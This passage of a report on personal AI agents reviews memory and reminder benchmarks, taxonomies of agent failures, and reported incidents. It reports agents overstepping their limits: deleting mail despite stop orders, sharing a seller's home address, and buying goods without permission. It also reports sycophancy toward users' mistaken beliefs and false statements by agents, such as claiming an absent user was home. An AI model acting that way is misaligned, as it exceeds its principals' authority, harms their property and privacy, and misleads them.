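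Whether GPT-5.2's needless reminders make it a worse assistant than GPT-4o depends on how bad a missed reminder is compared with a needless one. Out of 100 occasions that call for a reminder and 100 that don't, GPT-5.2 misses 2 and gives 56 needless reminders, while GPT-4o misses 37 and gives 17 needless ones. GPT-5.2 is better if a miss is more than (56 − 17) / (37 − 2), or about 1.1, times as bad as a needless reminder. If occasions that don't call for a reminder are nine times as common as those that do, a miss has to be about 10 times as bad. GPT-5.2 is still better then for reminders about a cello, but perhaps not about an umbrella. The test occasions that don't call for a reminder are designed to closely resemble ones that do, so the rate of needless reminders is probably lower in ordinary conversation.

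Instructions that reduce missed reminders mostly increase false alarms, and vice versa. In a sample of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance. Its score on clean triggers rose from 60% to 88%, but its score on the controls fell from 88% to 53%. When they warned GPT-5.2 against false alarms, its control score rose from 42% to 55%, but its score on messages with an added request fell from 92% to 57%.

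To check whether the models had lost the fact, the researchers added a direct question, such as where the cello was, to the end of the same conversations. They wrote 440 of these questions and lengthened the conversations with unrelated dialogue. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. But its unprompted use of the same facts fell from over 90% in conversations that contained little else to under 40% in longer ones.

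The exception was the user's own rules, where GPT-4o still intervened about 90% of the time at 100,000 tokens. A message about an $80 takeout order shares words with a rule about takeout orders, whereas more than 94% of the message pairs about belongings, deadlines and interrupted work share no content words. Similar wording therefore seems to matter even when the model has the whole conversation in context and doesn't need to search for it.

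GPT-4o is an old model, and the decline looks less severe in a newer one. At 40,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 still scored 92.6% on clean triggers, though only 78.3% when the user added a request.

A principal can help by asking for a reminder when she mentions the fact. Adding a phrase such as "give me a heads-up if I forget" raised GPT-4.1's score on belongings and similar cases from 57.4% to 100%, and from 31.5% to 80.6% in the longer conversations. But she has to foresee which facts she will need, and people have assistants largely because they don't foresee this.

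Models can also fail to follow explicit instructions. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting instruction together with questions to answer or articles to summarize. Compliance fell by as much as 19.5 percentage points, and it fell most for instructions about how to end the reply. Repeating the instruction prominently, with a reminder after the task, brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%, but it also lowered o4-mini's accuracy on single math problems from 93% to 86%. Mittal also reports a fall from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem with a chain of three, so the formatting can't account for the whole drop.

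An agent is more likely to forget a reminder if it does demanding work before the reminder is due. Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen reasoning model solve a competition math problem before the message that should have prompted a reminder. The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after the problems that took the least reasoning and about 40% after those that took the most. Among its longest attempts, it remembered more often when it had solved the problem (47.1%) than when it had failed (37.8%). A personal agent may therefore be most likely to forget a promise just after struggling with another task.

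### A short memory that is always visible

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with several kinds of memory. With the whole conversation in its context, it did the right thing in 60.0% of all tasks. Ordinary retrieval lowered that to 51.6%, and Mem0 to 53.2%. Only a simplified version of Letta did better than the full conversation, at 62.3%.

Letta's advantage came from the core facts it always keeps in context, in a block of at most 2,000 characters. After each message, a language model selects anything in that message that belongs in the block. In one conversation about photography, the user mentions an anniversary toast at 4:45 and later, while sorting camera files, asks what time it is. The search-based systems returned messages about photography, but Letta already had the toast in its block.

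This works because the agent judges a fact's importance when the user mentions it, and at that point an anniversary toast obviously has a deadline. A search has to find the toast later, from a question that doesn't hint at it. In the deadline tasks, the block held the needed fact 93.0% of the time, while Letta's search found it 4.2% of the time. Ordinary retrieval found it 56.6% of the time, but only 15.4% when the user added another request, because the extra request shifted the search toward its own topic.

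The block did less well in other cases, holding the needed fact in only a third of those about belongings and similar risks and in almost none of those about interrupted work. It also made needless reminders more common. GPT-4.1 correctly gave no reminder in 54.7% of the controls with Letta, compared with 76.8% with the full conversation. A note that stays in view after the risk has passed may keep prompting the model to mention that risk.

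### A simulated week of errands

TriggerBench tests what an assistant writes in a conversation. PM-Bench, which Liu and Gabriel adapted from a psychological test called Virtual Week, is closer to the work of a personal agent. It simulates seven days in 80 steps. At each step the agent has to continue an ordinary activity, such as making breakfast, and decide whether any of its pending tasks is due. Some of the 81 scored tasks are due at a set time and others after an event. The agent can't see the clock, its email or nine other sources of information unless it checks them.

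Liu and Gabriel tested eight models with several kinds of support. They used F1 to score how well the tasks the models performed matched those that were due. "Wrong actions" in the table is the total for all eight models.

| Support | Average F1 | Wrong actions | Done: tasks set on an earlier day | Done: tasks that had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| A to-do list the agent keeps | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
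| Periodic prompts to check, if the agent wants them | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Prompts to check every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |

Prompting the agents every 30 minutes helped with tasks that had changed, but it more than doubled wrong actions, and the agents completed fewer of the tasks set on an earlier day. Even with these prompts, they completed only 15.8% of the tasks that required checking something other than the clock, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens on a website. More checking is evidently not enough, since a setup in which a coordinator directed three helper agents checked information 1,661 times, compared with 106 for single agents without support, yet its average F1 was 45.2%.

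The to-do list uses the fewest resources of these aids and produced the fewest wrong actions. It did poorly on tasks from an earlier day, but the gap was four successes out of 56, which could easily be chance. The best support also depended on the model. GPT-5.4 did best with optional prompts, at 79.1%, while GPT-5.3-Codex did best with no support, at 78.9%. All these results come from one simulated week, so small differences between setups mean little.

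No setup completed even half of the changed tasks. This is the most troubling result for a personal agent, because people often reschedule.

### Knowing a fact without acting on it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, measured the gap between recalling a preference and using it, across 1,000 preferences of simulated users. For each preference, one test asks about it directly and another presents a situation where the preference should affect the answer. In their example, a user asks for help polishing an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The agent stores the allergy, then recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts in a later conversation.

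The best of 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% with the full history and 54.6% with Mem0, so a good memory system can help a weak model act on preferences, not only recall them. Systems were worst at acting on preferences about health, followed by those about therapy and emotions, although they recalled the therapy and emotion preferences especially well.

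Claude also had trouble recalling preferences that users mentioned in passing, like the allergy in the email. It recalled 49.0% of these, compared with 99.3% of those that users stated outright. An agent would often learn of a promise to Sam from a message about something else.

Feng and colleagues then looked for the cause of 722 failures in which Mem0 had passed the recall test. Supplying the original conversation fixed 30.7% of them, so those were search failures. Another 53.0% were fixed only when the researchers stated the preference outright, which means the model had failed to infer it from the conversation. In the remaining 16.2%, the model ignored the preference even when it was stated. These results support storing "allergic to peanuts" as its own line and not only as part of an email. But the test covers only situations where the preference matters, so an agent that mentioned her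 allergies in every reply would score well.

Newer models still show the gap. *Before You Continue*, a study from November 2026, tested whether 13 models notice that a rule about timing now applies. In its opening example, a user has a tooth extraction under sedation at 11:30 and may drink clear fluids only until two hours before arrival. At 10:05 the user asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, even though the cutoff had passed 35 minutes earlier.

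The models caught 30.5% of such violations on average. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9%, far more than Kimi K3 in second place (47.8%) or GPT-5.5 (36.6%). When the action was allowed, the models raised false alarms only 1.95% of the time on average, though Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate, at 6.98%. Claude Opus 5's results suggest that a model can catch far more violations without giving constant needless warnings, which GPT-5.2 failed to do in TriggerBench. But the two tests use different controls, and TriggerBench's instructions encouraged models to give warnings. A human annotator also agreed only moderately with the automatic scoring in the main part of the study (a kappa of 0.53), and agreed least on the cases where no warning was due.

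Poor arithmetic explains little of this. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, the models usually worked out the elapsed time correctly when asked. In 62.1% of the cases where a model got the time right, it still missed the violation when the user made an ordinary request. Telling the models how much time had passed corrected fewer than half of all the misses. They were also unreliable when the stakes were high, catching 35.5% of violations involving medication, medical procedures and emergencies.

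Developers could improve this immediately by putting a timestamp on every message. The model caught 36.1% of violations when every message had one, compared with 18.6% when it knew only the current time and the time of the original event. When the conversation contained no times, models asked about them in only 3.7% of cases.

### Applying a fact where it doesn't belong

An agent that uses stored facts more readily will also misuse them more often. This misuse, called over-personalization, is applying a stored personal fact where it is irrelevant, outdated or misleading. Preferences are especially easy to misapply. As Ding and colleagues point out, an agent weighs a fact as evidence but applies a preference as a standing instruction. The agent therefore needs to know which tasks a preference covers and for how long.

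*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways an agent can misuse a stored fact. An old preference can override a newer one. If the principal gave up meat last year but has since started eating it again, a memory search for restaurant preferences will find both statements, and the older one may be the closer match. Personal taste can also affect decisions that belong to a group. In one of the paper's examples, a user who likes concise writing is working on a team report, and the agent should still include the details the report requires. Booking the principal's favorite sushi bar for an office lunch would be the same mistake. A preference can also distort a comparison, as when an agent ranks the laptop its principal likes above one with better specifications.

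A user's stored beliefs can also make an agent's factual answers less accurate. Suppose a user once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. The agent may treat the old remark as evidence and confirm the belief the user was trying to check. When an agent goes along with a user's past beliefs or preferences at the expense of accuracy, Xiang and colleagues call it memory-induced sycophancy. When they placed misleading memories before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the mistaken memory rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

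*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with short lists of memories in their instructions, as many chatbots do. In 200 cases, a memory from one part of the user's life could leak into an unrelated answer. For example, some models applied a user's traits to other people the user asked about. In another 200, the memories could push the model to agree with the user, a form of sycophancy. The median model failed 53% of the leakage cases and 97.8% of the sycophancy cases.

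Those rates exaggerate how often a single reply goes wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that make models fail, and counted a failure if any of three replies was bad. For a model that fails 53% of cases on this rule, the share of bad replies must be between 22% and 53%. The lower figure assumes that every case is equally hard, since 1 − (1 − 0.22)³ is about 0.53. For sycophancy, the range is 72% to 97.8%, which is still very high.

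Models that were good at using memories when needed weren't necessarily good at holding back. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of leakage (4%) and sycophancy (59%), but failed 23% of another 100 cases in which it should have used a memory. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of those cases, but failed 18% of the leakage cases and 87.5% of the sycophancy cases.

### What the remedies improve and worsen

The first remedy in this table addresses forgetting, while the other three address over-personalization. "Useful facts missed" is how often the model failed when it should have used a memory.

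| Remedy | What improves | What worsens or stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a record higher when a linked commitment is due (Groff) | In hard cases, the needed record is in the top five 95.5% of the time, up from 0% | The agent needs an accurate list of commitments |
| Group memories by domain (Hannoon and colleagues) | Leakage falls by 8.8 points; useful facts missed fall from 23.3% to 20.7% | Sycophancy stays at about 95% |
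| Show only memories above a similarity threshold (Hannoon and colleagues) | Leakage falls from 56.2% to 24.4% | Useful facts missed rise from 23.3% to 71.3% |
| Have a second model choose the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage falls from 50% to 31% | Useful facts missed rise from 19% to 27%; sycophancy barely changes |

Groff's method keeps a ledger of commitments, each with a date or a condition. When one comes due, the search multiplies the similarity score of any linked record by 1.3. Suppose the promise to Sam has a similarity of 0.40 to "Sort out dinner," and an old restaurant booking has 0.50. The boost raises the promise to 0.52 and puts it first. If the promise started at 0.35, it would reach only 0.455 and stay behind the booking. Multiplying keeps a due commitment from displacing all other records, but it adds the least to the scores of records that least resemble the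 request. Doubling the score instead put the needed record first in all 22 hard cases.

Groff built the ledger from the answer key, so the results show what the ranking could do with perfect information. A real agent would first have to notice the promise in an ordinary message, which Feng and colleagues found difficult even for good models. It would also have to recognize when the promise's condition had been met. Groff's simple matching rules detected this in 13 of 16 reworded messages. The experiment stopped once the search found the record, so it doesn't show whether a model would act on it.

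The ledger marks resolved commitments as closed, without deleting them, so that they stop producing reminders. None of the 53 test cases with a resolved commitment produced a false boost, whereas all 53 would have if the ledger had ignored the resolution. The answer key again supplied the resolutions, and PM-Bench's results on changed tasks suggest that agents would often fail to close the right entry themselves. Closing an entry by mistake is usually worse than leaving one open by mistake, because the principal gets no warning instead of one reminder too many. An agent should therefore have clear evidence before it closes a commitment.

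*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups each user's memories by domain, under headings such as health, finance and schedule, and lets the sorting model add its own headings. The seven models tested still saw every memory, which is an advantage over keeping separate models for work and family, since those could hide the clash between Thursday's call and the promise. The benefit of grouping is modest, and it shrinks when a memory belongs under several headings, as Sam's visit belongs under both family and schedule. The tests also used at most 16 memories per user, and an agent that has read years of mail would have far more to sort.

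Similarity thresholds reduce leakage mainly by withholding memories, including the ones the agent needs. At the strictest setting Pulipaka and colleagues tested, leakage fell to zero and sycophancy to 14%, but the models failed 97% of the cases that required a memory.

Sycophancy is hard to reduce by sorting or filtering memories because the memory that causes it is often on the right topic. The user's belief about the Great Wall is highly relevant to a question about the Great Wall, but the model needs to treat it as a belief and not as evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues got their best balance between restraint and usefulness from instructions, refined by an automatic search, that told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. A developer could label each stored memory as a fact or an opinion and record which people and occasions it covers.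 A memory that reads "Prefers sushi; applies to her own meals" would still help an agent choose the user's lunch, and would give it a reason to ask her colleagues before booking theirs.

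## Errors caused by missing personal context

Suppose an agent moves Thursday's dinner with Sam to Friday evening, but Sam flies home on Friday morning. Not knowing about the flight could explain the mistake, but the agent might have chosen Friday even if it had known, for example by misreading the date. To find out, someone would have to rerun the task with the flight details included and nothing else changed. If the agent stops proposing Friday, the missing information caused the error.

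One run with the fact and one without it aren't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Suppose the agent proposes Friday in 12 of 20 runs when it isn't told about the flight and in 3 of 20 when it is. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. If e₀ is the error rate without the fact and e₁ is the rate with it, supplying the fact removes (e₀ − e₁) / e₀ of the errors. Here that is (60% − 15%) / 60%, or 75%, and the other 25% would happen even with the fact.

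The supplied fact must not contain the answer. "Don't propose Friday" would also remove the error, but then the agent would only be following an instruction. The agent may also do better if a note about Sam's flight appears right beside the request, because that placement hints that Friday is a problem. A fairer test would put the flight confirmation in the principal's mail, where the agent would normally find it.

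Testing one missing fact at a time can miss the cause of an error when the agent needs two facts together. Suppose a user asks an agent to schedule dinner with Sam, and she knows two people by that name. Telling the agent that her brother flies home on Friday won't help unless it also knows that her brother is the Sam she means.

### Four causes of the same mistake

A missing fact is only one possible reason for the wrong message to Sam.

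| Cause | How the agent comes to send it | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact was absent | Nothing the agent can read mentions the flight | Telling it about the flight |
| The fact was held but unused | The confirmation is in her mail, but the agent doesn't look for it or ignores it | Putting the flight in front of the model |
| Permission was exceeded | She asked for a draft, and the agent sent it | Software that blocks sending until she approves |
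| The model simply erred | It has the flight in view and misreads the date | A better model, or a check on its work |

It is best to check whether the agent had permission to act before supplying a missing fact, because the fact can hide an overstep. Suppose a user asked only for a draft, but the agent sent the message. Knowing about her flight would improve the message, and she might never complain, but the agent would still have overstepped, as some agents did in AuthorizationBench.

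If the agent had permission, the next check is whether it could have found the fact. The flight was absent if her mail, calendar and stored memories don't mention it. If they do, the agent had access to the fact and didn't use it, which TriggerBench showed can happen even when the user mentioned the fact earlier in the same conversation. Stating the flight plainly beside the request then separates unused facts from simple errors, because an agent that still proposes Friday is making a simple error.

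Errors caused by missing context need different remedies from errors with other causes. Giving an agent access to more of its principal's mail helps only when the agent lacked a fact it needed, but it reduces the principal's privacy either way. A developer who blames every mistake on missing context will collect a lot of personal data to fix errors that have other causes.

Causes can also combine. Summer Yue's agent exceeded its permission, apparently because it had lost the instruction that limited it. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she sent it messages ordering it to stop while it was deleting her mail, and the deletions continued. Those messages might have replaced the lost instruction, but the agent may not have read them during its run. The episode therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed her original instruction if it had still been in context.

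### Persona2Web

*Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) comes closest to this test. It gives agents tasks on 105 real websites, such as finding a doctor or a book, and leaves out details that only the user's browsing history can supply.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to invent 50 users and about 2,000 history entries for each, spread over a year. The entries are searches, site visits, purchases, bookings and reviews. An agent has to infer the user's preferences from patterns in the entries, since only 3.56% of them contain a preference word for word. The researchers also canceled or altered about a tenth of the entries to imitate the noise in real records.

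Each request comes in three versions. The clear one, for example, asks for a female doctor near Southside Jacksonville on Zocdoc, a site for finding doctors. The next version replaces Zocdoc with "my preferred website." The vaguest also replaces the place and the doctor's gender with "my usual area" and "my preferred provider gender." Comparing the clear version with the vaguest one therefore shows the effect of supplying the missing details while keeping the rest of the task the same.

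Kim and colleagues tested two web agents, AgentOccam and Browser-Use, with five models each, and added a component that searches the history. A separate model judged whether the agent had found the right facts, applied them, and finished the task. A run counted as a success only if it earned full marks on everything. The table gives average success rates for the three strongest models, o3, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-80B.

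| What the request leaves out | Can the agent search the history? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Website and preferences | No | 0% |
| Website and preferences | Yes | 7.8% |
| Website | Yes | 16.3% |
| Nothing | Yes | 23.8% |

The best single result on the vaguest requests was a 13% success rate. Stating every detail tripled the average success rate, but it lowered the failure rate only from 92.2% to 76.2%, a reduction of about 17%. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues replaced the history with a written profile that stated the user's preferences, GPT-4.1's success rate with Browser-Use rose from 13% to 27%, which cut its failures by 16%.

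Both shares probably understate how often unstated facts contributed. An agent that chose the right site and filters still failed if it got stuck on a page, which meant many runs had more than one error. With the written profile, GPT-4.1's score for finding and applying preferences rose from 0.69 to 0.89, a much clearer improvement.

Agents sometimes ignored personal details even when the request included all of them. One agent looking for an external drive filtered by capacity and port but ignored the budget. Others applied the right facts but couldn't operate the site. Llama-3.3-70B with Browser-Use and Gemini 2.5 Flash with AgentOccam each succeeded 2% of the time in one of its setups, for nearly opposite reasons. Llama scored fairly well on personal facts (0.68) but badly on finishing the task (0.20), while Gemini was better at finishing (0.40) and worse on the facts (0.49). Their equal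 success rates therefore don't mean that they needed the same remedy.

The scoring made the 0% without history inevitable, so that result doesn't show that missing facts cause failures. Half the marks for personalization are for finding the fact in the history, which an agent with no history cannot do, even if it guesses the fact correctly.

Without the user's history, AgentOccam filled the gaps with random values and carried on, whereas Browser-Use asked the user to clarify and stopped. Nobody was there to answer, so the benchmark counted both as failures.

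Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in using personal facts into four types:

- **Retrieval failure.** An agent asked for news of the user's baseball team didn't find the Baltimore Orioles, because several entries mentioned the team but none called it a favorite.
- **Utilization failure.** An agent found that the user looks for concerts in Los Angeles, then searched for concerts everywhere.
- **Redundant access.** An agent searched the history for "usual shore excursion preferences," found nothing, and had to search again for activity type, activity level and price.
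- **Hallucination.** An agent shopping for a monitor found no minimum review score in the history, and applied a filter for four stars and up anyway.

For AgentOccam with Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly half of these errors were retrieval failures, in which the agent had a fact but didn't use it. Invented preferences were less common. The invented rating is better described as a simple error, because the agent had already established that it had no such fact and could have left the filter off or asked.

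Persona2Web can't show how often a principal's records lack the needed fact, because its histories were built to contain the answers. Nearly all of the facts in them are also preferences. An agent that did well on Persona2Web could still miss a promise to Sam, since a browsing history would rarely contain one.

The success rates are not very reliable. In March 2026, three months after the original tests, Kim and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-80B with Browser-Use. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 13% to about 2%, even though its scores for choosing websites, applying preferences and finishing tasks all rose. They describe the two sets of results as consistent and don't explain the drop. The 17% is therefore a rough figure, and it comes from models that are now old. As models get better at operating websites, unstated facts should account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

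### Complaints on Reddit

Persona2Web's users are fictional, but *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) covers failures that real users reported. The researchers collected 163,487 posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to pick out posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. These 4,367 posts, 2.7% of the total, described 6,623 separate failures.

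In a check against human labels, 95% of the failures the classifier reported were correct, but it found only 66% of the failures present, so the posts probably contain more than it reported. MANDATE, the taxonomy that Mittal and colleagues built from the posts, has 23 categories. None of them is specifically for missing personal context, though a missing fact could have contributed to failures in several.

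| Category | Share of failures | Where a missing fact could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | Probably seldom |
| Violating an instruction | 13.0% | The user had stated it, so the agent lost it or didn't use it |
| Departing from the agreed plan | 11.5% | The agent knew the plan, but perhaps not why the user wanted it |
| Acting outside the task | 7.5% | Mostly permission, though the agent may not have known what the user counted as the task |
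| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% | A question could have supplied a fact as well as permission |
| Planning unwanted work | 1.8% | The agent may not have known what the user already had |

In one case from the last category, an agent kept proposing to build a new email service for someone who already had one. The complaint doesn't show whether the agent lacked this fact or had it in its files and overlooked it.

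These posts are weak evidence about personal agents for other reasons too. The largest communities are about coding or running models at home, where the facts that matter concern software more than family or commitments. Mittal and colleagues also left out pure capability failures, such as an agent that can't solve a programming problem, so readers can't use their counts to compare errors caused by missing facts with simple errors.

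A category's share of the Reddit failures also doesn't indicate how common it is, as a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users showed. Participants first tried to describe a delegation failure of their own, and only half managed to describe a specific one. They then read descriptions and examples of five categories and said whether they had experienced each. How many participants reported experiencing a category had almost no correlation with its share of the Reddit failures (0.03) or with how often participants had mentioned it before seeing the examples (−0.06).

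Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the survey's estimates are rough. For example, one of 14 had experienced an agent exposing information, which is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about a third.

Participants also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. Errors from missing facts are probably underreported for a similar reason. A principal whose agent books a dull restaurant has no particular reason to suspect that the agent never learned about the place she and Sam have gone to since they were children.

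### The 695 incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers more serious cases. The Carnegie Mellon University team searched two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 in which something had gone wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 overlapping kinds of failure, again without a category for missing personal context.

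The most common kind, with 261 incidents, was boundary violation, in which an agent reaches further or does more than the user thought they had delegated. The user was involved at each step in 170 of these, and the agent acted largely on its own in the other 91. Boundary violations made up 38% of the incidents at each level of autonomy. The databases contain only what somebody chose to report, so these equal shares do not establish that autonomy makes no difference. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the sizes of their counts.

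In one of the 261 cases, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She had given it permission to edit the photo, so this looks more like a simple but bad error than a case of exceeded permission.

Another incident resembles the "clean up my desktop" example in OpenAI's old Model Spec. A user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files, to tidy a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Wang and colleagues list it under limited visibility, because the user couldn't see which files the agent was removing. The agent may not have known that the photographs mattered. It may equally have seen that the folder was full of them and deleted it anyway, or deleted it by accident.

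Both taxonomies describe what users noticed. Establishing that a fact was missing requires knowing what information the agent had when it acted, which a Reddit post or a news story seldom includes. These studies show that agents ignore instructions and overstep in ordinary use. They don't show whether missing personal facts explain 2% of the failures or 40%, and the lack of a category for such errors is not evidence that they are rare. A user's complaint that the agent "should have known" a fact doesn't establish that it was missing either, since it may have been in the agent's memory. Estimating the share would require logs of what each agent could read and a way to replay the task with simulated tools, so that the replay doesn't send real messages.

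Wang and colleagues instead argue from their incidents that a model's setup, including how much it did between points where a person was involved, shaped failures more often than its competence did. On that view, a preview of the files would have saved the photographs regardless of what the agent knew about them, though an agent that knew more would need fewer previews.

### The Muse keyboard sale

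In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Meta's Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. The commentary site Chatbots Behaving Badly gives the fullest account. Robb was selling a small keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. He had given Muse pickup times, payment options and his address as the pickup location, and told it to keep its messages "short, casual, and human." When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time."

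Muse accepted an offer of $10 and sent the buyer the address. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The family left after more than 20 minutes, and Robb got a negative rating.

It would be too simple to assign the whole episode to one cause, because Muse did several things wrong.

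| What Muse did | What it had to go on | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted $10 | The $15 price and "Allow Always" | Exceeded permission, or didn't know his lowest price |
| Sent the address | The address, given for pickup | Misjudged its permission; the fact was there |
| Said that Robb was home | Apparently nothing | Simple error |
| Reportedly sent the address again | An instruction to stop | Held the instruction but didn't follow it |

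The address is the hardest of these to judge. People give a pickup location so that buyers can come to it, and an agent allowed to answer buyers could reasonably think it was also allowed to tell them where to go. Robb took "Allow Always" to cover replies to messages, and expected Muse to consult him before accepting an offer. In his view, then, Muse should have shared the address only after he had agreed to a sale.

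That expectation could be called a missing fact, since Muse would presumably have waited if he had stated it. But Muse could have learned it by asking a short question, and a $10 sale was hardly worth the risk of not asking.

The claim that Robb was home shows a weakness in the test. Muse probably would not have made this claim if someone had told it that he was out, so by the test a missing fact caused the error. But a person who didn't know where Robb was would have tried to find out or said nothing. Supplying his location would fix this one message, but Muse could still invent something else the next time it lacked a fact. When an agent states something it has no grounds for, the mistake is better classified as a simple error.

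Robb says he then told Muse to stop sharing his address, but when he tested it with the help of friends, it shared the address again. If so, this is the clearest failure of the four, because Robb had explicitly withdrawn whatever permission the agent had, and it needed no more information about him to comply. His account doesn't show whether the instruction had dropped out of the model's context window, as Yue's apparently did, or was still there and had no effect.

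Nearly everything known about the sale comes from Robb. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong and that he and the buyer made amends. Fortune's *Meta Muse AI agent shares man's home address with Facebook Marketplace buyer* (Sataua, 2026) tells the story in much the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation. Meta, which presumably has the logs, could rerun the sale, adding each fact and instruction in turn.

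### A bank statement, a swimsuit and 84 eggs

Shane Mac, a chief executive, connected his bank account to Grok Bot, a set of always-on agents from xAI. His balances and spending then appeared in his company's Slack, where employees could read them. Accounts of the cause conflict. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that the leak happened after agents shared one cloud computer. The Ukrainian news item *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* ("AI agents leak personal data and buy without permission"; InternetUA, 2026) attributes it to a mix-up of chat names.

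If Ancell is right, the problem was nearly the opposite of missing context, because an agent working for the company had access to facts about Mac's private life. Separate computers would have prevented the leak. If the names caused the error, the agent either didn't know which chat was private, which would be missing context, or knew and picked the wrong one. Running the task again with each chat's members listed would show which happened.

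Under either explanation, Mac should have had a chance to catch the mistake. According to Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026), the agents stop for approval before they send or publish anything. Either that step failed, or somebody approved the post without seeing where it was going.

InternetUA also reports that a shopper asked an agent to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one without the usual confirmation and paid for it with an earlier refund. If the report is accurate, the agent exceeded its permission, since she had asked only for suggestions. The evidence is thin, because InternetUA credits another Ukrainian site, ITechua, and cites no first-hand account from the shopper.

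A similar purchase is much better documented. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had given Operator his address and the logins for his grocery services, but not permission to buy, and it bought the eggs anyway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the price as $31.43 and notes that OpenAI's safeguard required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI acknowledged the failure.

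The best example of a simple error is an unwanted order of 72 eggs. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an investor named Matt Smith gave an agent a photo of his shopping list, and it added four cartons of 18 eggs to his cart. When Smith asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. Smith replied that his list had no such line, and the agent then said it had added the eggs for no reason. A note that he needed no eggs would have prevented the order, but the list already told the agent what to buy. Smith evidently checked out the cart himself, so he also missed the eggs in the kind of review that drafts depend on.

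An agent's explanation of its own mistake is therefore poor evidence of the cause. The misread line was a plausible explanation, and Smith could reject it only because he had the list. When Robb asked Muse for an explanation, it said it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to share the address, and added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." That may be accurate, but a model can write such an explanation without any record of why it acted.

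InternetUA also briefly mentions wrong restaurant bookings and mix-ups in the guest lists for children's parties. These are the most likely of the autumn's reported errors to have come from missing information. An agent could easily invite the wrong Emma if it has no access to a record of which of two Emmas is in the child's class. But InternetUA doesn't report what the agents knew, and errors this small rarely get more detailed coverage.

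## Privacy costs of a well-informed agent

An agent with a list of the children in the class would be less likely to invite the wrong Emma, but it would hold details of twenty families who never agreed to share them with it. An agent can also disclose the facts that help it choose well, draw conclusions from them, or leave them stored with the company that runs it.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, an idea she called contextual integrity. On this view, a patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about a rash, but does lose privacy if the doctor tells the patient's employer.

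The theory describes a flow of information with five parameters, which *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) lists as subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle sets the terms of the transfer, such as "in confidence" or "with the subject's consent."

Suppose an agent tries to free Thursday evening by writing to its principal's colleagues: "Can we move the 6:30 call? My brother is getting divorced and is only here for one night."

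| Parameter | Sam's email to his sister | The agent's message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Sam | The agent, in his sister's name |
| Recipient | His sister | Her colleagues |
| Subject | Sam | Sam |
| Type of information | The state of his marriage | The state of his marriage |
| Terms of transfer | In confidence | None that Sam agreed to |

The information is the same in both columns, but it has reached new people on terms that Sam never accepted. Changing one parameter could make the message acceptable. If Sam had said she could tell anyone, the terms would allow it. If the agent wrote only that she has a family commitment, it would be sending a type of information that colleagues routinely share, and that would probably still be enough to get the call moved.

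The theory identifies what an agent should check, but the agent still has to learn the norms, some of which are unsettled. For example, Sam wrote to his sister, but her agent read the email too, and people haven't yet agreed whether confiding in someone includes confiding in their software.

### Four separate costs

The message to the colleagues discloses information to the wrong people, as did Muse's message giving Robb's address to a buyer. A well-informed agent can also reduce privacy in three other ways.

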